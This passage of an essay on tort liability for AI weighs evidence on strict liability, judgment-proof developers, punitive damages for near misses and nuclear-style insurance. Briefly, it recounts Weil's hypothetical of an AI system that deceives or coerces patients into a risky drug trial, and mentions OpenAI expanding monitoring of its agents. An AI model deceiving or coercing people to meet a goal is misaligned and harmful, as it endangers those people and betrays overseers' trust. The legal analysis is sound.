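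American states differ on whether a careless company must also pay a deliberate wrongdoer's share of the damages. Under the Restatement, it must if it carelessly failed to guard against that specific kind of wrong. That seems right when the precaution a developer neglected was meant solely to stop such attacks. The rule is harder to justify for a small deployer, which could end up paying nearly all the damages for a minor mistake.

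## Whether strict liability made earlier products safer

Economists have studied since the 1980s whether making companies pay for injuries made products safer, and they have found a smaller effect than people who compare AI with power tools or dynamite often assume. A liability rule can prevent injuries, drive products off the market or get money to victims, and it may do one of these without the others. In the 1980s, for example, lawsuits made a childhood vaccine much more expensive without making it any safer.

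### Accident rates

California adopted strict liability for products in 1963, and most other states soon followed. If the rule made products safer, accidents should have fallen faster afterwards. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the studies that had tested for this effect. George Priest compared accident statistics from the 1970s and 1980s with the growth in lawsuits and found no visible effect. John Graham found no statistically significant link between lawsuits and American road deaths from 1950 to 1988.

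Both studies could have missed a real effect. Priest's figures included accidents not caused by defective products. If defective products cause 5 per cent of all accidents and strict liability prevents a fifth of those, the total falls by only 1 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. Graham measured liability by counting reported court cases about how well cars protect people in a crash, a rough guide to how worried manufacturers were.

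Graham also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a collision. He concluded that none of the safety improvements required lawsuits, because customers or regulators would eventually have forced them, but that lawsuits probably made some happen sooner. Improving a product sooner still saves lives, as it seems to have done with steamboat boilers.

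Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability to customers is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, because buyers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators watch the popular ones closely. Like Weil, they thought the case for liability was stronger when a company injures strangers, so their doubts apply more to harm a chatbot does to its users than to damage an escaped agent does to a hospital. Their doubts also apply less to AI than to cars and medicines, because officials don't yet regulate AI nearly as closely.

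Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the studies measured only what happened when courts moved from negligence towards strict liability, not what would happen if injured customers couldn't sue at all. They also cited 1983 interviews in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave engineers no clear idea of what to change. But executives may misjudge their own motives, and a new design doesn't always prevent injuries.

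Their main point is a good defence of product liability as a whole, but not of strict liability in particular. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether strict liability adds anything to negligence, and the studies that come closest to answering that question found little effect. Those studies are inconclusive because lawsuits also multiplied in those years for other reasons, so nobody could isolate the effect of strict liability.

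### Small aircraft

Makers of small private planes spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin, a lawyer who had represented one of them, compared fatal accident rates before and after 1970, roughly when strict liability reached the industry. The rate fell steeply before 1970 and more slowly afterward. The slowdown is hard to interpret because the easiest improvements may have come first.

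Lawsuits may have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, link the rise in liability costs to a 90 per cent fall in sales of new planes. Owners kept flying old ones, and some people built their own, which crashed more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Liability probably wasn't the only reason sales fell, since AVweb's *Do you have a dream?* also mentions the loss of tax breaks for companies that owned planes. Something similar could happen with AI if fear of lawsuits delays driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, because people would go on driving themselves.

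In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law as a natural experiment. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents when a plane reaches that age should come from its owner or pilot. They followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003.

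In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reports an estimate that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent once the plane's manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners retired old planes and flew less at night, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure fell markedly.

The study shows that some people take more care when they can't expect compensation. It doesn't show that liability fails to improve design, because it deliberately held design constant. It also compares liability with almost no liability, so it isn't evidence for negligence over strict liability. For AI, the finding applies best to businesses that supervise their own agents. A courier firm might watch its carts less closely if the developer had to pay for every accident. The finding applies less to the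 pedestrian, who can do little to avoid a cart that swerves onto the pavement.

### A vaccine that companies stopped selling

The vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT) occasionally caused serious reactions, and many parents believed that it had damaged their children's brains. Polinsky and Shavell describe work by Richard Manning, who found that lawsuits against manufacturers rose from about two a year between 1978 and 1980 to 217 a year between 1985 and 1987. The vaccine's safety didn't change, but its price rose twentyfold. More than a million fewer preschool children received it, and for a time only one company supplied it commercially in the United States.

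Some of those parents may have refused the vaccine because a 1982 television documentary frightened them, rather than because of the vaccine's price. The documentary probably also encouraged lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky add that vaccines are a poor test of liability, because biology and the FDA limit how quickly a manufacturer can change a vaccine. A newer pertussis vaccine with milder side effects was already in use in Japan, but American infants didn't routinely get it until the 1990s.

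Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation scheme funded by a tax on each vaccine dose. Injured people apply to the scheme before suing the manufacturer, and they don't have to prove negligence or a defect. This separates compensation from deterrence, because the scheme pays victims but also reduces the threat of lawsuits against manufacturers.

A similar scheme for AI would suit a useful system whose makers don't yet know how to make it safer. It would be a poor choice for a chatbot whose developer could quickly fix the problem, because fixing it wouldn't lower the tax.

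### New products

Beyond aircraft and vaccines, the evidence on whether liability discourages new products is mixed. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more of their revenue on research. At the average level of liability, the increase in research was about 15 per cent, but the relationship turned negative where liability costs were very high. One explanation is that companies invest in safer designs when injuries cost them money. Another is that inventive companies sell riskier products and so pay more for insurance.

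Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a case in which liability clearly reduced invention. Vitek, a jaw implant maker, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

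Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears might have reduced demand for them. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. American companies' patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad, so the shortage of materials is a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, but they didn't subtract the cost of injuries that those devices might have caused.

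DuPont's experience suggests that AI developers could also stop supplying medical companies. A foundation model's developer might earn a few thousand dollars a year from a start-up that makes a medical app, and face a claim for millions if the start-up went bankrupt after injuring patients. It would then be sensible for the developer to refuse to serve medical start-ups, as it was for DuPont. This is a serious objection to Sharkey's proposal to make developers liable as suppliers of components. The objection is weaker when the model generates most of the app's output, because the model may then write all of the advice that harms a patient, whereas a polymer doesn't determine how a jaw is repaired.

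Actual lawsuits seem to do less lasting damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device companies and 37 groups of lawsuits, which contain 215,483 individual cases. During litigation, which typically lasted seven years, a company introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products of the kind at issue. The lawsuits didn't harm its other products or slow its patenting, and it began introducing new products of that kind again soon after the cases ended.

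The products it introduced after the lawsuits also had fewer and less serious reports of harm than its earlier ones. This is some of the best evidence that suing manufacturers makes products safer, but the lawsuits may not account for all of the improvement, since regulators and doctors would have been reacting to the same faulty devices. The study also doesn't separate the effects of strict liability from those of negligence.

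Courts may be especially hard on new technology. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a new product can be safer overall but carry unfamiliar risks, so a bias against such risks would discourage companies from selling it. This might well happen with a driverless car that killed half as many people as human drivers do, but sometimes in ways no human driver would.

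### What victims receive

Compensation is the clearest benefit of liability, but it is expensive to deliver. Polinsky and Shavell cite a national survey in which victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid in tort cases. In two studies of asbestos lawsuits, the figures were 37 and 42 cents. Lawyers and administrators took most of the rest. In the DPT cases, legal costs were about five dollars for each dollar of compensation.

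Many victims also have insurance. About 85 per cent of Americans had health insurance when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, and an insurer can often claim part of what a victim wins. Goldberg and Zipursky answer with a hypothetical driver whose faulty brakes cause $100,000 of losses, of which his insurance covers $30,000. He settles for $60,000 and keeps $30,000 after paying his lawyer $20,000 and his insurer $10,000. That still leaves $40,000 of his losses uncovered, but most people in his position would consider the extra $30,000 important.

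About half of tort damages are for pain, grief and other nonfinancial losses. Polinsky and Shavell think customers gain little from these payments, which they fund through higher prices and wouldn't buy as insurance themselves. Most parents, for example, don't insure against the death of a child. They may be right about compensation, but their argument leaves out the effect on deterrence in the chatbot cases. A teenager's death usually causes his parents little financial loss, so a company that had to pay only for financial losses would have much less reason to prevent it.

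Strict liability could make each case cheaper by removing the argument over carelessness. But it would also bring more cases to court, and the two sides would still have to argue over causation, which is often the expensive part. Experts disagreed for years about whether the DPT vaccine caused brain damage, and they could disagree for just as long about whether a chatbot caused someone's psychosis.

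### Lawsuits that led to recalls

Injured people's lawyers sometimes discover dangers that regulators have missed. General Motors sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position during driving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. An article reposted on the blog Workers' Compensation (2014) reports that an engineer working for a victim's lawyer exposed the fault, which the company had known about for more than ten years. GM eventually paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty switches linked to 124 deaths.

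Conor Reynolds looked at car recalls more widely in a 2016 article and found that those following lawsuits were on average four times larger than others, and that most involved more dangerous defects. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for people's right to sue, summarises the article in *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019). The comparison doesn't prove that lawsuits caused the recalls, because lawyers prefer cases with many victims and serious injuries, and regulators would have noticed some of those defects anyway. News coverage may also have mattered, since Astvansh, Wang and Wei found in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) that it affects companies' decisions to recall seriously dangerous products.

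Even a justified recall may not prevent many injuries. McDonald (2009) argues in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that vehicle faults play no part in the great majority of crashes. Lawsuits can also discourage companies from agreeing to recalls if the suits continue afterward. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2015), a federal appeals court gave this as one reason for ending a class action against Toyota.

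Victims who sue can search for evidence under negligence as well as strict liability. More victims can afford to sue under strict liability because they have less to prove, but a company that expects to lose may settle early and ask for secrecy. A victim may reasonably accept the money, even though the public then learns nothing from the case.

### Asbestos and the reasons not to test

Lawsuits can also give a company a reason not to look for danger, or to hide what it finds. In the 1930s, American asbestos companies paid the Saranac Laboratory in New York to study the effects of asbestos dust on animals, on condition that the companies would decide what to publish. Some of the mice developed tumours, but the laboratory left out the findings about cancer when it published its work in 1951. Fear of lawsuits probably contributed to this secrecy. Litigation eventually exposed it in the 1970s,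 when lawyers uncovered much of the industry's correspondence.

All this happened before American courts adopted strict liability for products, so the stricter rule can't have caused it. Negligence also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that knew about a danger is more clearly careless. Judges have tried to correct this by requiring companies to investigate. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker with asbestos disease, holding that a manufacturer must test its products and keep up with what experts know. None of the companies he sued had tested how its products affected insulation workers.

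In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed asbestos victims to recover for a missing warning even if nobody could have known of the danger when the product was sold. It did so partly because it expected this to encourage companies to do more safety research. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the court largely pulled back from that rule and again let manufacturers argue that a danger had been unknowable.

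Some invented figures show when the *Beshada* approach would encourage research. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a chatbot has an undiscovered fault. If it does, the fault has already done $40 million of harm and will do another $60 million. A $2 million study would find the fault, and a $10 million change would prevent the remaining harm.

If victims can prove that the chatbot harmed them, a strictly liable developer expects to spend $20 million without the study and $12 million with it, including damages for the harm already done, so it pays for the study. Under a negligence rule that excuses unknown dangers, the developer pays nothing if it stays ignorant and expects to spend $4 million if it investigates and repairs the fault. It therefore does not investigate unless it thinks a jury would call that careless.

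Now suppose victims can prove causation for only 5 per cent of the harm without the study, but 80 per cent with it. Even under strict liability, the developer then expects to pay $1 million if it doesn't do the study and $10.4 million if it does. Strict liability therefore encourages research into harms that victims can already trace, such as a wrong dose of medicine in a saved conversation. It does much less to encourage research into harms that only the developer's research would reveal, such as users slowly becoming more dependent on a chatbot.

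There is some evidence that companies have reason to worry about what they disclose. For twenty years the FDA kept reports of harm from about 100 kinds of medical device in a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo (2024) found that whether such reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits.

Fear of lawsuits also affects what engineers write down. A car industry contributor to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) complained that even "a sketch on a napkin" might become evidence in court. In a 2008 presentation, GM advised employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap" in their reports. Avoiding such words makes it harder for engineers to persuade anyone to repair a defect.

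This matters more for AI than for most products, because outsiders usually can't examine a closed model's weights, training data or internal tests, whereas a victim's engineer could buy a GM switch and take it apart. So Ramakrishnan has good reason to worry that lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating. Strict liability would give developers less reason to avoid producing proof of carelessness, but they would still have reason to avoid producing proof that their product caused the harm. His case for regulation therefore holds under both strict liability and negligence.

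### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

Several AI companies have changed their products soon after someone sued them. Character Technologies announced new safety measures when Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. A year later it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a week after the Raines sued.

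The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but other pressures came at the same time. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, and California passed a law on such chatbots the following month. Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers that summer, after a Reuters investigation rather than a family's lawsuit. About three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had begun reminding ChatGPT users to take breaks.

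OpenAI's wider monitoring of its agents is even harder to credit to a lawsuit. The company made the change before California sued. A nonprofit had sued earlier, but OpenAI had other reasons to act, namely the Hugging Face attack and the outside test of its monitoring. It may still have acted partly because it expected to be sued.

These changes don't show that strict liability works better than negligence, because both families sued on both grounds and no court had ruled on either company's liability. There is also no good evidence yet of how many injuries the changes prevented. Parental controls help only if parents know that their child uses the chatbot, and teenagers can lie about their age. The companies' internal messages would be better evidence of why they acted, and the ongoing lawsuits may make some of them public.

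## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

A court can't collect more from a company than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court would award. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if its product could do enough harm to bankrupt it several times over. Weil writes in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

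Ramakrishnan imagines a developer, worth less than $1 trillion, that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of damage in one case and $5 trillion in the other. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it picks the more profitable release.

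### A firm with $5 billion to lose

Ramakrishnan also gives figures for a developer choosing how much to spend on safety. The developer has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 2 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of harm. The three available safety regimes cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The table shows the costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Total cost to society | Firm's expected loss | Total cost to the firm |
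|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

The $200 million regime is best for society, but the firm does best with the $10 million one because it can lose only $5 billion of the $200 billion.

Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treat the $50 million regime as reasonable care, adopting it costs the firm $50 million, while the cheapest regime costs $60 million including expected liability. The firm therefore adopts the $50 million regime, which it wouldn't do under strict liability.

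Suppose courts require the $200 million regime. Learned Hand's comparison supports this standard, because the regime costs $150 million more than the $50 million one and avoids another $800 million of expected harm. But the firm can ignore the standard, buy the cheapest regime and expect to pay $60 million in all. A court would therefore get more safety from this firm by setting the standard too low, at the $50 million regime, than by setting it correctly. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt either of the two more expensive regimes, but on his own figures that seems right only for the $50 million one.

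These results assume that the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion the same as a certain loss of $50 million. Founders who dread losing their company would spend more on safety. Managers who expect to leave within a few years might spend less, since a rare accident will probably happen after they have gone.

The calculation also assumes that courts judge care accurately. After a $200 billion catastrophe, a jury might blame even a careful firm. If the firm bought the $50 million regime and had only an even chance of persuading the jury that this was enough, its expected cost would be $62.5 million, and it would go back to the cheapest regime. The firm would need at least a 60 per cent chance of persuading the jury to justify buying the $50 million regime.

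The figures assume that spending on safety leaves the firm's assets unchanged. But victims can't collect money the firm has already spent, so safety is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. Trout notes that this matters little when an accident is unlikely. Here it would save the firm $200,000 on the $200 million regime.

A firm can have the right incentives with less than $200 billion. With the same risks and prices, it would choose the best regime under strict liability if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose. Under a negligence rule that required that regime, $30 billion would be enough. Negligence therefore has an advantage, but neither rule would give a firm with $5 billion the right incentives.

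Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices may save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability they can't say this, so he expects business managers and programmers to make more of the decisions. This is plausible, though it depends on the leaders believing that a jury would take those practices into account.

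### Which developers could pay

Trout asked in 2025 which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurance can cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money from investors, unless the disaster frightened the investors away.

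He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay isn't the industry's main problem. He worries more about the race for customers, and about companies spending too little on safety research because their competitors benefit from it too. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep even $80 billion in cash for accidents, though he admits this is a hunch. His test also measures what insurers can cover, not how much harm AI could do. Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar catastrophe would exceed the net assets of any one of these companies.

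Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

There is evidence from other industries that companies take more risks when they can't pay for the damage. Trout cites studies of environmental harm, including one of oil and gas drilling, that found a strong effect. He adds that compulsory insurance can reduce this effect.

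### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happens. He calls a risk uninsurable if nobody could collect damages after the harm occurred, because the developer would be bankrupt, the courts would have collapsed or everyone would be dead. When a system causes a smaller harm that suggests it could have caused a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

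Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning its probability multiplied by its size. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected compensable harm. EP is an elasticity that measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harm.

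Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them become ill. If releasing this system also created a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected harm from that risk, N, would be $1 billion at $10 million a life, which is about the figure US regulators use.

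Suppose also that the deceived patients are owed $10 million in compensation, and that a second group is owed $10 million because the system made ordinary mistakes about doses. Reducing the deception would reduce the catastrophic risk by the same proportion, so the deception has an elasticity of 1. Reducing the dose errors would lower the risk by only a fifth as much, so they have an elasticity of 0.2, and the average is 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $833 million in punitive damages and the second group about $167 million. Halving either harm alone would have saved the developer $5 million in compensation. It would also have saved $500 million in punitive damages if the developer had halved the deception, but only $100 million if it had halved the dose errors, because that would have cut the catastrophic risk by just 10 per cent.

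American law would have to change before courts could do this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer can create a serious risk without either. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The ratio in this example is 50 to 1. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

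N is also very hard to estimate. Weil suggests that specialists could test whether a system can cause particular kinds of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to try. Adding up the results would give a minimum figure. The jury would have to base its estimate on what the developer knew or should have known when it released the system, not on information that emerged later.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan told Weil that experts disagree deeply about these risks. Weil answered that juries don't have to be right in every case, as long as their errors don't all go in one direction. But if one expert says the chance of a million deaths was 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the jury has to choose between $1 billion and $10 million in damages. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with the number of warning signs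 on a checklist. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and thinks it would leave juries with more discretion than it appears to.

Weil's plan also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Suppose only one in four such systems would do some smaller, traceable harm first. The developer would expect to pay $250 million for a $1 billion risk. A court could correct for this by awarding $4 billion when a smaller accident happens, and the formula allows that if CT means the harm a court would have expected at release. Weil suggests using the harm actually done, which is easier to measure but leaves the developer paying too little.

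Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might even respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the catastrophic risk alone. He proposes giving the elasticities a lot of weight, so that a developer gains most from precautions that reduce both. That helps only if courts can identify those precautions.

Punitive damages can also be too large for the developer to pay. At the same $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected harm of $80 billion. Weil therefore wants compulsory insurance. Officials would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover, and the developer could release the model if it found a policy it could afford. This would also restrain a developer that doesn't believe in the danger, provided its insurer does. But some states, including California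 and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

### How nuclear plants are insured

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without a limit on their liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the system Congress created in 1957. A reactor's owner bears all the liability for nuclear damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, which makes its liability close to strict. In return, the law limits the total liability for an accident.

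The money comes from two layers of insurance. The owner of each site must buy $500 million of coverage, the most that insurers offer. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells this coverage with a single limit for the site's lifetime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average 2025 premium as about $1.5 million a site.

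If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds $15 billion, and a possible 5 per cent surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of the worst accidents could wait more than six years for the full amount. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond the limit.

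No American accident has come close to using the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors, compensation would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $42 billion or more. Critics of the Act therefore call it a subsidy, while supporters value the certainty and speed of the payments.

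*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. Trout argues that a limit needn't make developers careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. If the law sets the limit well above a developer's assets and requires insurance for the difference, the developer pays for more of the risk than before.

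Suppose the firm in Ramakrishnan's example must carry $20 billion of insurance, at a premium that matches its risk, and could also lose its own $5 billion in assets. The three regimes would then cost it $260 million, $175 million and $225 million in total, so it would choose the $50 million regime instead of the $10 million one. It would choose the best regime only if its insurance and assets together exceeded $37.5 billion.

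But if the insurer can't tell the regimes apart and charges the same premium for all of them, the firm saves nothing on insurance by being careful and will buy the cheapest regime.

### How far AI resembles a nuclear plant

The nuclear scheme can raise $16 billion because it spreads the cost over 95 reactors. Only a few companies build frontier AI models. Five of them would have to promise more than $3 billion each to match the nuclear total, and $40 billion each to cover Ramakrishnan's $200 billion catastrophe. A disaster that frightened investors away from one developer could also frighten them away from the other four, so all five might have to pay just when they were least able to raise money.

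Nuclear insurers know roughly what kind of accident to expect. Radiation escapes from a known place, makes people ill and contaminates land. An AI catastrophe could be a cyberattack, an epidemic or something nobody has thought of, and lawmakers would have to decide in advance which events the scheme covered. Trout suggests defining them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the systems damaged. A reactor's size is also a rough guide to its danger, so reactors below 100 megawatts pay only into the first layer. No single measurement is a similar guide for AI models, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards work.

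Putting all the liability on a reactor's owner makes sense because nobody else can run the reactor. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may run or alter their own copies. Holding the original developer exclusively liable would give victims someone to sue, but it would also excuse a hospital that retrained the model carelessly. Exclusive liability fits better when the developer runs the model on its own servers.

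The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every reactor and can refuse a licence to an owner without insurance. American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so a law requiring insurance would need another means of enforcement, such as fines or a ban on selling uninsured models.

Congress uses a different method for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The government covers all their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules. Employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. Officials can impose these penalties before an accident, and a company can usually afford a fine, so this method largely avoids the judgment-proof problem. But it requires officials to know which rules to write.

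### When insurers make companies safer

Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only if their efforts more than offset the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, make them pay part of each loss, and fund safety research. But when many insurers compete, they may charge too little in order to win business, and none wants to fund research that also helps its competitors. Some have helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information, which is one reason Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

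He expects insurers to help most with large accidents that injure strangers, since companies already have a reason to protect their own customers. He proposes a single insurer for the leading AI developers, preferably one they own together. It could afford experts and wouldn't risk losing customers to a more lenient competitor. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance company that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

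The nuclear industry meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers has no competitor for liability cover and sends engineers to inspect plants. Plant owners also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job. Owners have a strong reason to support such discipline because they all pay into the second layer if one of them has a serious accident.

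AI developers that jointly owned an insurer might monitor one another in the same way. But they might also agree on lenient standards, and because they compete fiercely, they would be reluctant to show one another how their models work. Premiums would also be hard to set. Insurers have covered nuclear plants without much accident data by having engineers study how a reactor could fail, but nobody can yet do that as reliably for an AI model.

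### What insurers cover now

When Trout surveyed the market in 2025, brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. A general liability policy might pay if a machine run by AI injured someone, and a technology company's professional policy might pay if its AI agent gave wrong information. Few policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Policies offered less protection against catastrophes. They almost always excluded warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limited what the insurer would pay on any one claim.

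Insurers have since begun to exclude AI more explicitly. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that they were preparing to do so. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers hadn't checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers have no common standard and that policies that don't mention AI may lead to disputes.

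Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, interviewed Erin Kenneally, who thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She says most companies haven't bought separate AI cover. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the other reports support what she says about exclusions.

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson scheme pays for those. Nothing similar replaces the cover that businesses are losing for AI, so the judgment-proof problem is relevant to ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. If the courier firm's policy excludes AI and its cart breaks the pedestrian's leg, she may win her case against a small company that can't pay her. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*,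 Allen (2026) is concerned that businesses will hesitate to use AI at all, and proposes four government measures to build up a market for AI insurance.
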